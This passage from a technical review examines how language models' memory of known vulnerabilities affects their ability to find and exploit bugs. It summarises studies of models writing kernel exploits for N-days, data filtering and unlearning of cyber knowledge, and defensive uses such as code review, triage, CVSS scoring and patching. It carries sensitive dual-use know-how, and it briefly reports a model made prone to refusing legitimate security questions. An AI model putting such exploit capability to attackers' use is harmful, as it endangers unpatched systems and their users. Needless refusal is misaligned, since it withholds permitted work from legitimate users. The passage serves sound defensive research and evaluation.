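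If the techniques really are new, the model could not have recalled them whole, which is evidence against the view that models only repeat documented methods. But a technique unknown to a group of experts may still appear in an obscure paper, conference talk or forum post in the model's training data. It may also combine two known methods in an unfamiliar way. Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview's work similarly, as applying well-understood exploitation methods to new flaws in new combinations, and added that most human specialists work this way too.

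### Training with and without the precedent

A simple first test would change only the prompt. Testers could run an existing model many times on FreeBSD's code as it stood before the patch, and include a description of CVE-2007-3999 in half the runs. The model's training data would have to end before March 2026. If the description raised the success rate, that would show the precedent is useful. If it made no difference, the model might already remember the Kerberos flaw or might not need it, and testers could not tell which.

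For a decisive test, researchers would train one model on a normal collection of text and code, and a second on the same collection without any material on CVE-2007-3999. They would have to remove the CVE record, the advisories, discussions of the bug and the repaired code in every copy of Kerberos, since a model could learn about it from any of these. To keep the amount of training equal, they could substitute material on an unrelated vulnerability. Both models would then search the FreeBSD kernel with the same instructions and number of attempts.

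A test on a single bug might give a result peculiar to that bug, so a better design would use many pairs, each made up of an old, fixed bug and a later bug that resembles it. Suppose there are 400 pairs. Model A trains on the old bugs from the first 200 pairs, and model B trains on those from the other 200. Both models then look for all 400 later bugs. For each later bug, one model has trained on the old bug it resembles and the other has not, so differences in difficulty between bugs largely cancel out. Differences between the two models largely cancel out too, because each has trained on the old bugs from half the pairs.

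| | Found with precedent | Found without precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Model B | 84 of 200 | 66 of 200 |
| Both | 184 of 400 (46%) | 136 of 400 (34%) |

In this invented example, the precedent adds 12 percentage points. The formula used earlier for temporal splits gives a margin of error of about 7 points, but the true margin would probably be smaller because both columns cover the same bugs.

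Training two frontier models for such a test would be extremely expensive. Researchers could use smaller models, but these may miss most of the bugs regardless of their training data. They could also train a finished model a little further, but its original training data will already have included many real precedents. Invented precedents would avoid that problem. Researchers would write small programs with deliberate flaws, produce fixes and advisories for them, and hide related flaws in other code. They would also have to repeat each precedent a realistic number of times in the training data.

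The pairs should include both related and unrelated programs. If earlier bugs helped only when the two programs shared an origin, as FreeBSD's code does with Kerberos, the models would mainly be detecting fixes that one copy lacks. If earlier bugs also helped when the programs were unrelated, that would mean a model can use a single recorded bug to find the same mistake in code that looks quite different.

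## Using recalled vulnerabilities to attack, and attempts to remove the knowledge

Besides looking for new bugs, an attacker can exploit N-days, which are publicly known vulnerabilities that remain unpatched on some systems. Linux has many because developers fix the main kernel first, and each distribution then has to adopt the fix. According to *Patch-to-PoC*, adoption often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year. Meanwhile, the attacker can read the patch, the advisory and everything else on the web. A model's memory helps only if it holds something those sources lack, or if the attacker can't reach them.

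Timing also limits how useful recalled vulnerabilities are to attackers. Just after a fix appears, most machines are still vulnerable, but the flaw is too new to be in any model's training data. A model is more likely to remember a flaw from years ago, but most owners have since installed the fix. The main exceptions are systems that owners rarely update, such as medical devices and industrial controllers.

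### From a CVE number to a full search

A model's memory should matter most when an attacker gives it only a CVE number and least when it can search the web. For CVE-2024-41010, a model with only the number has to recall that the flaw is in the Linux kernel and what the error was. If it also has the patch, it can see that developers replaced a flag with a counter and work out why. With a search tool, it can fetch the CVE record, Borkmann's explanation and any published exploit.

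There seems to be no published test of attacks that start from a CVE number alone. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with 17 models drafting exploits for 68 CVEs at six levels of information. The first level gave the description without the number, the second added the number, the third added details from the NVD, and higher levels added security advisories and related material from GitHub. GPT-5.2 then graded each draft against a published exploit, without running the draft.

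Scores rose substantially at the third level and then plateaued. If the models had remembered the NVD entries, supplying the details should have made little difference. The step from the first level to the second is less informative, because a good description may already identify the CVE, making its number redundant.

Most CVEs also have no public attack for a model to remember. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (Nong and Cai, 2026) examined 7,474 CVEs in open-source projects from 2012 to 2024. Of these, 73.0% had an available patch, but only 16.8% had a public trigger, meaning an input that sets off the flaw.

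Search can make up for a CVE record that lacks detail. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) describes a pipeline that follows the references in a CVE record and then searches the wider web. For one poorly documented flaw, CVE-2023-25668, the references led to a working demonstration.

Results like this can't show what a model remembers. *AXE* (2026) raises the same problem with an earlier evaluation, which gave a newer model internet access and tested it on older CVEs, so its results can't separate skill from memory and retrieval.

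### GPT-4 with and without descriptions

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), an early study now of historical interest, tested whether an agent with a terminal, a browser and web search could exploit 15 known vulnerabilities. Given the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) at least once in five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. The other nine models exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%).

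Without the CVE description, the GPT-4 agent had to find the flaw before exploiting it, so the drop in its success rate from 87% to 7% doesn't measure its memory of CVEs. It identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited one of those. With the description, the agent also had web search, so it could have found published exploits.

Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff. With descriptions, GPT-4 exploited nine of these (82%) and all four of the older ones, but four cases are far too few to show that memory helped. The paper reports that, without descriptions, GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the newer flaws. That figure matches five out of nine, but no whole number out of 11. If the calculation left out the two newer flaws that GPT-4 never exploited, all five flaws it identified were newer than its training data, whereas memory would have favored the older ones.

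In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) disagreed with the study's conclusions and described its test set as mostly common types of flaws in web frameworks. Success on such flaws is little evidence of success on harder targets such as the kernel.

### Supplying what a model could have remembered

Testers can also check whether a model remembers old flaws by adding public information about them to the prompt. If the model already remembers the information, its score should hardly change.

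*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 web vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2024. *Patch-to-PoC* compared kernel patches with and without the developers' written explanations. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* gave agents a description and a patch, with or without a working trigger, and asked for a specific step towards an exploit, such as reading protected memory. The table shows the results for the best model in each study.

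| Study | Model | With less information | With more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Description: 8% | Description, patch and affected files: 34% |
| *Patch-to-PoC* | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Patch without explanation: 39% | Patch with explanation: 56% |
| *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Linux | Claude Opus 4.6 | Description and patch: 56% | Description, patch and trigger: 92% |

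The extra information helped in every study, which suggests that the models didn't already have it in usable form. Zhao and colleagues attribute 86.4% of failures to missing context, such as how an application arranges its files. All the applications were open source, so this information was public, but the models couldn't recall it well enough to use it.

The evidence is limited because some of the flaws were newer than the models' training data, and a prompt may help a model use something it already remembers. Most of the results also come from a single attempt per task.

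*Patch-to-PoC* gives the most detail. Its agent had no internet access and only had to trigger the 100 kernel flaws, which is easier than taking control of the machine. On average, each of the 56 successes in the table cost about $2.50 and took 12 minutes. A second run produced 52 successes, and further attempts at the remaining flaws brought the total to 64.

The agent succeeded more often when the patch revealed more about the flaw. It triggered six of the eight flaws whose explanations included concrete steps, but only six of the 13 whose explanations didn't mention a triggerable fault.

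The researchers also examined 13 flaws that had published technical write-ups but that the agent never triggered in any setting. The agent had misunderstood the cause of eight of them, and a web search could have led it to the explanation. Some of the write-ups may have been published after the model was trained, but the others would have been available for it to learn from.

The agents knew a lot about operating the kernel in general. When the researchers removed the usual command-line tools for two networking subsystems, the agents wrote programs that called the kernel's interfaces directly, and success rates didn't change significantly. The agents also read more source code, so they weren't relying on memory alone. But this general knowledge is probably more useful to an attacker than a remembered CVE record, because no single patch or advisory contains it.

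### Anthropic's N-day tests

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable. For each, it tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control, and more than half of these attempts succeeded. In a few cases, such as CVE-2024-1086, the model referred to published walkthroughs.

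Carlini and colleagues accept that the model may have drawn on prior knowledge, but they doubt it, because the exploits they describe were about as sophisticated as those it wrote for zero-days. This is a good reason to think the model could have written these exploits without memory, but it doesn't show that it did. Memory could also raise the success rate or save time without making the exploits more sophisticated. The model also chose the 40 flaws itself, so it may have favoured ones it recognised from published accounts.

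A second Anthropic test deals with this better. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the training cutoff of every model tested. The models had no internet access and received the program before and after the fix, a comparison of the two, and Microsoft's advisory. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and gained full control with eight, at about $2,000 each. In a separate test on 18 recent Firefox patches, it triggered 14 flaws and wrote eight working exploits.

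The model couldn't have remembered the Windows flaws, so a model doesn't need to remember a particular vulnerability to carry out this kind of attack. Memory also doesn't explain why the models performed differently, since neither had read about the flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the flaws but gained full control with none. However, Xiao and colleagues included no older Windows flaws for comparison, so the test doesn't measure how much memory would have helped.

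Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* reports a similar result for a new flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. No public exploit existed, and two agents developed their own by reading the source code, debugging, and using trial and error.

Memory might help more when an attacker doesn't care which flaw they use. *ExploitGym* (2026) gave agents 898 tasks, each with a known vulnerability and a trigger. Mythos Preview broke in on 226 tasks but used the assigned flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 broke in on 210 and used the assigned flaw in 120. *ExploitGym* notes that agents may already know about other flaws in old software, though in the logs they more often discovered a stronger flaw near the assigned one. A model that recognises an old version and remembers its easiest flaw saves an attacker some work, but an attacker with web access can look up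 the same flaws in a vulnerability database.

### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, which means removing selected documents before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compared weak and strong filters, and combined filtering with later safeguards. But the study filtered out biological knowledge, so the results may not carry over to software.

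Code is probably harder to filter. CVE-2024-41010 can reach a model through its CVE record, its patch, and many copies of the faulty and repaired files. Deleting all of those files would also remove much of what the model needs to understand the kernel.

The alternative is unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge in a model that has already finished training. The developer collects a "forget set" of dangerous text and a "retain set" of text whose content the model should keep. A simple method continues training with this objective:

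loss = retain loss − λ × forget loss

Each loss measures how badly the model predicts the text in that set. Training lowers the total, which makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while keeping it good at predicting the retain set. The number λ controls how much weight training gives to forgetting. If λ is too high, the model may stop writing coherent text.

Newer methods are designed to do less damage. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) concentrates on the informative tokens in a passage, since a dangerous sentence also contains many ordinary words. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal activity as it runs.

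### What the WMDP scores measure

The standard test for this work is WMDP, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure dangerous knowledge and reduce it through unlearning. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) treats each subject as a separate target and reserves 20% of the questions for the final test, including about 400 on cybersecurity.

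The activity-altering method lowered the cybersecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. With the correction for guessing described earlier, the share of questions the model could answer without guessing fell from about 24% to 2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

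A score so close to chance may mean that the method removed too much. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a manual check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, 20 of which tested harmless knowledge, such as the command for changing a file's permissions. A model that had forgotten only the dangerous material should still answer those 20 as well as before. For Gemma 2 9B, which originally scored 58%, the ideal score after unlearning would be:

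(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 0.30

The ideal score would be about 37% if the model originally knew all the harmless answers. The same calculation for Zephyr gives a range of 28% to 37%, so its score of 26.5% suggests that some harmless knowledge was also removed. But the lower end of that range is within the margin of error.

WMDP is also a weak measure of whether a model can carry out an attack. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open model for programming, uses the WMDP questions to test knowledge and has separate practical challenges for agents. After unlearning, a model could fail the questions and still work out a flaw from the patch that fixes it.

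### The cost to coding skill

Security knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A programmer avoiding a use-after-free bug and an attacker exploiting one both need to understand when memory becomes unsafe to use. This overlap complicated the method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which marks dangerous passages during further training instead of erasing them. General text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities when the subject was biology, but for cybersecurity the researchers added 4,173 harmless security documents because the model was otherwise prone to refusing legitimate questions.

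There is little evidence about how much unlearning reduces a model's coding skill. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, the activity-altering method and *ICCU* (2026), which makes a model refuse by adding rules to its prompt, all use MMLU to check for side effects. *Mark, Don't Erase* looks separately at the MMLU questions on computer security and computer science. MMLU is multiple-choice, and a model can answer its questions well without being able to write or repair a program.

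A model's combined MMLU score can also barely change when its knowledge of one subject is badly damaged. The test has about 14,000 questions, only 100 of them on computer security. If a model's score on those 100 fell from 80% to 25%, its overall score would fall by just 0.4 points. Zephyr's 0.85-point drop could therefore mean almost no harm to its computing knowledge or a great deal. A better check would be to have the model write code, fix ordinary bugs and repair vulnerabilities before and after unlearning.

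### Where removal would matter

Removing the knowledge should matter least for an agent with web search, which can look up the CVE record or patch. It also matters less for a closed model, because the company that runs it has other defences. When *ExploitGym* tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit.

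Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't withdraw it or control how people run it. Users can leave out filters and any other safeguard that works only while the model is running, including *ICCU*'s rules and the method tested on Zephyr. Developers can keep the knowledge from these users only if the weights don't contain it. Unlearning may not remove it permanently, because researchers have recovered knowledge that seemed to be gone. Filtering the training data looks more promising, since the model never learns the material.

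Removal should therefore have its largest effect on an open-weight model running offline, where the weights may be the only source of information. But an attacker can download the public CVE records and the kernel's change history in advance. Nong and Cai's system uses open-weight models that run locally. With access to the patches, it generated valid triggers for 74.8% of 250 CVEs that had no public trigger. Without the patches, the rate was 65.1%. The system had the source code in both cases, and its models had extra training for the task.

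Users can also add knowledge to an open model by training it on new material, but this doesn't reliably make the model better at attacks. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on more than 4,500 CVEs with exploits. Its score for drafting exploits that run an attacker's code rose from 6.6 to 9.4 out of 26, but its score on path traversal flaws fell from 13.5 to 10.2. Removing knowledge from a model would probably hinder casual users more than attackers willing to prepare.

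The evidence for these arguments is indirect, because no published experiment seems to compare attacks by a model with and without its vulnerability knowledge. Researchers could train two models that differ only in whether vulnerability information was filtered from their training data, then have both attack the same N-days with only the CVE number, with the patch, and with full search. If the normal model succeeded on 20%, 50% and 60% of them, and the filtered one on 4%, 46% and 59%, memory would have added 16, 4 and 1 percentage points.

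The test should also include flaws disclosed after the training cutoff. Neither model could remember those, so if the filtered model did worse on them too, the filter would have removed general skill along with the memory of particular bugs.

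## What the memory gives defenders, and where it misleads them

Removing vulnerability knowledge from a model would also take it away from people who use models to protect software. What a model remembers helps them most in code review. It is almost useless for a CVE published last week, and it can make a model look better at scoring and repair than it is.

### Code review

A reviewer has to know what can go wrong, and frontier models recall this well, answering about 95% of questions on the CWE catalogue correctly. To review the code behind CVE-2024-41010, a model has to recall that a true/false flag is a poor way to track a shared object, then check whether two components can use the object at once. It can do this without the CVE record.

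Models often fail to use this knowledge until someone asks for it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had coding agents fill in missing code at the sites of known memory errors. When an agent wrote vulnerable code, the researchers asked the same agent to review it for bugs, and it identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five older models similarly detected 70 of 89 flaws in their own code. A separate review pass is therefore worth running, even with the model that wrote the code.

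Both figures cover only flawed code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would score 100%. A familiar pattern can lead a model to report a flaw that developers have already fixed, and several small models wrongly flagged FreeBSD's repaired function. Knowledge of general bug classes also doesn't cover a project's own rules about locks and ownership, so reviewers still have to supply them.

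### Triage

Triage means deciding which vulnerabilities to deal with first. To do this, an analyst needs to know which versions are affected, whether a fix exists and whether attackers are using the flaw. For a famous old CVE, a model may remember background such as how the flaw works and what attackers did with it. This can save reading time, but the list of affected versions, the available fixes and the attackers' activity may have changed since the model was trained.

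A model may remember little about a typical old CVE, and it cannot remember one published after its training. It may still produce a fluent answer about the wrong product. A triage tool should therefore fetch the current CVE record and the vendor's advisory every time, and check that the product in the model's answer matches the one in the record. The model can then use its general knowledge to explain these documents rather than supply the facts itself.

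### Severity scoring

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, such as whether an attacker needs physical access or can work over a network. Each value has a numerical weight. Four of the weights give the exploitability part of the score:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

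For a flaw that an ordinary user of the machine can easily exploit without anyone's help, this is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83. If the attacker can reach the same flaw over a network, the first weight becomes 0.85 and the result rises to 2.84. One wrong value can therefore noticeably change the final score.

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could choose these values from a CVE's description alone. The study used more than 31,000 CVEs published from 2019 onwards, with two worked examples in each prompt. The prompts left out the CVE numbers so that a model couldn't use one to recall the published score. The table shows accuracy for the best model, for one of the weakest, and for always choosing the most common value.

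| Metric | Most common value | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 58.7% | 71.6% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 77.7% | 89.0% |
| Scope (whether damage spreads beyond the faulty component) | 67.8% | 69.5% | 76.7% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 55.7% | 78.1% |
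| Availability | 39.7% | 51.1% | 68.0% |
| Average | 57.4% | 65.8% | 79.0% |

With an average accuracy of 79% per metric, GPT-5 still gets many scores wrong. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight metrics right for only about 15% of CVEs. The errors probably cluster on difficult records, which would make the true share higher.

Combining the models raised average accuracy only slightly, from 78.6% to 79.5% on held-out data. All six chose the wrong availability value for the same 28.7% of CVEs. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame descriptions that omit details such as the privileges an attacker needs. The official values are also inconsistent. In an earlier study cited by Jafarikhah and colleagues, 68% of human participants changed their ratings when they scored the same vulnerabilities again.

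The researchers also added information to the prompts for 1,000 CVEs from 2024. Product identifiers and CWE numbers made little difference to accuracy, but the CVE number led to an increase that they call large without giving its size. They conclude that the models were retrieving scores they had seen. That is plausible, though the number could also help a model that remembers only records with nearby numbers. Either way, a scoring tool tested on old CVEs with their numbers included will look more accurate than it will be on new ones.

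Even without the CVE number, a model may recall a vulnerability's score from a description copied from the record, because the text is long and distinctive and the model may have seen it next to the score. Jafarikhah and colleagues accept that some overlap with the training data is possible but argue that recall doesn't drive the results, because the models fail when the description lacks important details. Part of their evidence comes from asking GPT-4o to explain a small sample of its own errors. This is weak evidence, since a model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced an answer. Comparing GPT-4o's accuracy on CVEs from before and after its October 2023 cutoff would be a better check.

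Newly found bugs have no published score for a model to remember. Schneier cites Anthropic's figure that security contractors agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings on 89% of 198 reports. This suggests that a strong model can rate severity without recall, but the model had investigated these bugs itself, so it had far more information than a short description provides.

### Patches that match the developers' fix

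When a model writes the same patch as the developers, it may have remembered the patch, or the bug may have only one sensible repair. Which explanation is right hardly matters for a live bug as long as the patch works, but it does matter when someone uses the result to predict how the model will handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how often models' patches resemble the originals on SEC-bench, a set of 300 known C and C++ vulnerabilities. Their score ignores comments and the wording of messages, and treats added and removed lines separately:

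DiffBLEU = 0.3 × token overlap + 0.3 × token overlap with extra weight on keywords + 0.2 × control-flow match + 0.2 × data-flow match

Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. On average, 11% of patches passed this threshold when a model received only the relevant code, and 25% did when it worked as an agent with the whole repository. The researchers suggest that the extra context helps models recall the fix. But the agents could also compile the program and run the crashing input, so they had a better chance of working out the right repair themselves.

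The 25% therefore measures similarity, and the share that comes from memory is probably much smaller. To estimate that share, we need to know how often models match fixes they can't have seen. In the kernel study that split crashes by date, Gemini 3 Pro matched developers' fixes about four-fifths as often for crashes after its cutoff as for earlier ones. That study used a different test of similarity, but its result suggests that most matches don't require memory.

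*PatchBench* makes the original patches harder to reuse by moving old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewriting the surrounding code. On its 213 tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the supplied crash 97.2% of the time, compared with 97.3% on SEC-bench. The agent therefore didn't need the old patch to stop a crash, but the comparison could miss a small benefit from memory because the tasks differ and both scores are close to the maximum.

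Stopping one crash is a low standard for a patch. Shen and colleagues also tested the patches on related crashing inputs, compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with a correctly repaired version's output, and ran the project's own tests. Only 59.2% of the agent's patches passed every check.

When a bug's cause is far from where the program crashes, shallow repair is a bigger problem than memorisation. CVE-2022-1276, for example, is a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when another component read them. The developers corrected the compiler, but the agent added a check where the crash occurred. In 92 SEC-bench tasks, the developers had repaired code outside the chain of functions active at the crash. An agent that remembered these fixes would have done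 the same, but 64% of the agent's patches changed a function inside that chain.

In *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, Camporese and Massacci (2025) proposed another test, in which the prompt marks the wrong line as vulnerable. They expect a model that relies on memory to ignore the mark and write the known fix. In their example, GPT-3.5 produced the developers' fix for a nine-line Java function even though the mark pointed to a line containing only a curly bracket. This suggests memorization, but a model that analyses code well should also ignore a misleading mark, especially in such a short function. When the mark pointed to a line after the flaw, GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong patch, so it didn't reliably reproduce the known fix.

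Some papers on repair tools rule out memory on weaker grounds:

- *ASAD* (2026) argues that models which had memorised Defects4J would repair nearly all its bugs, whereas the best result was 32.5%. But a model could remember a tenth of the fixes and still fail on most of the rest.
- *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) tests its tool on vulnerabilities fixed after GPT-4o mini's release, which is a sound method, but uses only five of them.
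- *CausalRepair* (2026) reports 289 repairs on rewritten Defects4J bugs, compared with 97 for the basic DeepSeek setup. The method clearly helps. The comparison can't show how much either count owes to memory, because rewriting often leaves a remembered answer usable.

A model that remembers a standard repair, rather than one particular patch, is useful to defenders. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) reports that models were most reliable on weaknesses with one accepted solution, such as replacing a weak password hash with a strong one. They did worst when the safe version required an extra check that nothing in the code suggested. The strongest model repaired 90% of the vulnerabilities overall.

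### Old bugs in new code

Models learn from both faulty and repaired code, and may reproduce the faults when they write programs. Early studies found that they wrote a lot of insecure code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one in which about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for risky scenarios were vulnerable. Such figures don't show whether the model copied a particular bug or made a common mistake.

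Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, compared models' code with 546 historical bugs from Defects4J that developers had repaired by changing existing lines. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line and had them continue it. They counted the first line of each continuation as buggy if it was closer to the faulty line than to its replacement, and discarded lines that resembled neither.

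| Model | Identical to the fix | Identical to the old bug | All buggy lines | Share of buggy lines identical to the old bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 184 | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 178 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 154 | 38% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 57 | 42 | 147 | 29% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31 | 27 | 115 | 23% |
| CodeGen 350M | 30 | 26 | 145 | 18% |
| Gemma 7B | 34 | 18 | 120 | 15% |

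Guo and colleagues put the average share of identical bugs at 44.44%, but the figures in their table average about 37% across the models, or 40% if we pool all the buggy lines.

GPT-4o's 83% is less alarming than it looks, because the model reproduced the fix exactly almost as often as the bug. It seems to have remembered many of these lines, or found them easy to predict, without favouring the faulty version. Some exact matches will also be ordinary mistakes that a person or a model could easily make without having seen the original. In one example, the programmer had written p1 where p2 was needed, and GPT-3.5 did the same.

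On a newer collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023, only 117 of GPT-4o's 567 buggy lines (21%) matched the historical bug. We would expect this if the model remembered Defects4J particularly well. But the newer faults also predate GPT-4o's training cutoff, and the two collections may contain different kinds of code.

In a 2026 study, Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched The Stack v2 for small Java bugs and sorted them by whether the faulty or repaired version was present. They also had models trained on that collection continue the code, giving each model five attempts per bug and counting only exact matches. In every group, the models wrote the bug more often than the fix, and they did so most when the training data contained only the bug. Training data that contained only the fix helped very little.

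Training on a bug therefore seems to make a model more likely to repeat it. This only partly explains why the models preferred bugs, because they did so even when the training data contained neither the bug nor its fix. The bugs that appeared in the data without their fixes had also lasted unusually long, so they may be mistakes that look especially natural to both people and models.

These models were small, and most of the bugs were not vulnerabilities. *Broken by Default* suggests a similar explanation for one frequent security error, in which models don't check whether a calculated memory size has overflowed. C programs on the internet rarely include this check either. Explicitly asking models to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on these tasks. That is consistent with a habit learned in training, though the study didn't examine the training data.

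The code already in a project may influence current agents more than their memory does. Sun and colleagues built 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair had the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version than in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code without the target flaw in 91% of attempts with the more secure project and 42% with the less secure one. Across five models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. Memory can't explain the gap, since each model had the same memory both times.

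The 91% is also mildly reassuring about memory, because GPT-5.6 Sol seldom reproduced the flaw in the historical code when the nearby examples were good, even though that code had long been public. Existing code had much less effect when it was unrelated to the task. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure web applications by 3.4 percentage points on average. A warning not to copy bugs reduced the damage in some cases but didn't reliably prevent it.

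*SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) reports no such effect in a simpler test with 200 vulnerable functions. Models shown the vulnerable version of a function reproduced flaws no more often than models shown the patched version. A single example in a prompt probably influences a model less than a repository whose conventions the agent is trying to follow. Fixing every copy of an old bug is therefore a practical way to stop agents from adding more.

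### Software unlike the training data

Schneier's prediction that models will do best on software resembling their training data comes from an April 2026 essay he wrote with David Lie. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations, including the makers of widely used systems, early access to Mythos Preview. Schneier and Lie thought this sensible for popular software but worried about industrial, medical and banking systems. An attacker who understood such a system could supply the knowledge the model lacked, while the system's defenders might have no access to the model.

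Some of the evidence supports them. Models found fewer flaws in a closed-source commercial product than in open-source projects, though the flaws differed. The models also did worse on questions about industrial security standards than on questions about general IT security.

Other results suggest that unfamiliar code alone is not much of an obstacle. Neutral rewriting barely lowered scores on Rust programs, and agents still prevented crashes on *PatchBench*'s altered tasks. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview also triggered most of the new Windows kernel flaws without access to the source code. But Windows is one of the most documented systems in the world, and none of these tests used code from a factory, a hospital or a bank.

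The argument is more convincing for unfamiliar rules than for unfamiliar text. A model that has learned about buffer overflows can look for one in an infusion pump that was absent from its training data. But that data may not include the fact that a certain command is dangerous while the pump is running, because only the manufacturer's engineers know that. Giving the model design documents and safety rules should help, as written guides to kernel rules seem to help AI reviewers.

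A commenter on the essay, Saaaaaaam, raised a different objection, asking whether finding bugs in these fields takes a model as strong as Mythos, since the software is often very insecure. If it is that insecure, models could be worse at analysing it than at analysing Linux and still find more bugs in it.

### Checking whether a reported bug is new

An AI-reported bug is a *duplicate* if someone has already reported the same fault in the same code. It is a *relative* if it repeats a known mistake in different code and needs its own fix. West, in *How to verify AI-discovered vulnerabilities aren't just training data echoes*, describes an AI agent that announced a discovery while almost quoting the number of a CVE from years before. His checks, with some changes, give a workable procedure:

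1. **Reproduce the bug on the current version.** Save the input that triggers it, the exact version of the code, the prompt and the model's full output. If the input has no effect, the model may have described a flaw that developers have already fixed.
2. **Describe the fault from the code.** Write down the file, the function, the missing condition and what an attacker controls. The model's own description may borrow from an old record.
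3. **Search for the same fault.** Check the NVD, the project's advisories, its bug tracker, its mailing lists and any patches awaiting approval. Search by file and function name as well as by description, because a fix can appear before its CVE record.
4. **Read the change history.** Find out when the faulty lines appeared and whether an earlier fix has since disappeared. A bug that has returned isn't a new discovery, but the maintainers still need to know about it.
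5. **Try any known fix that looks relevant.** Apply it to a test copy and run the saved input again. If the bug disappears and the fix addresses the fault from step 2, the report is almost certainly a duplicate.
6. **Search more widely for relatives.** Look for the same function or the same missing check in related projects, older versions and programs that share code.

West compares descriptions automatically and treats a similarity above about 0.6 as a near-certain match. That threshold is untested. Different flaws can have very similar descriptions, so a high score is a reason to read the record but probably doesn't make a match near-certain.

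West also suggests running the model again after disguising the names in the code. This can indicate how the model found the bug, but not whether the bug is new, and one rerun isn't enough. If a model finds a bug in 30% of attempts, the model will miss it in a single rerun 70% of the time, even if the new names make no difference. With ten reruns, the chance of missing it every time falls to about 3%.

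CVE-2026-4747 shows why the wider search matters. The overflow would have looked entirely new to anyone who searched only FreeBSD's records and change history. Searching for the same function in other projects would have led to the Kerberos fix of 2007. West's sample script would have missed that fix, because it starts with CVEs from 2010 and skips any record that doesn't mention the package. FreeBSD still needed its own patch, so its flaw was a relative of the Kerberos one.
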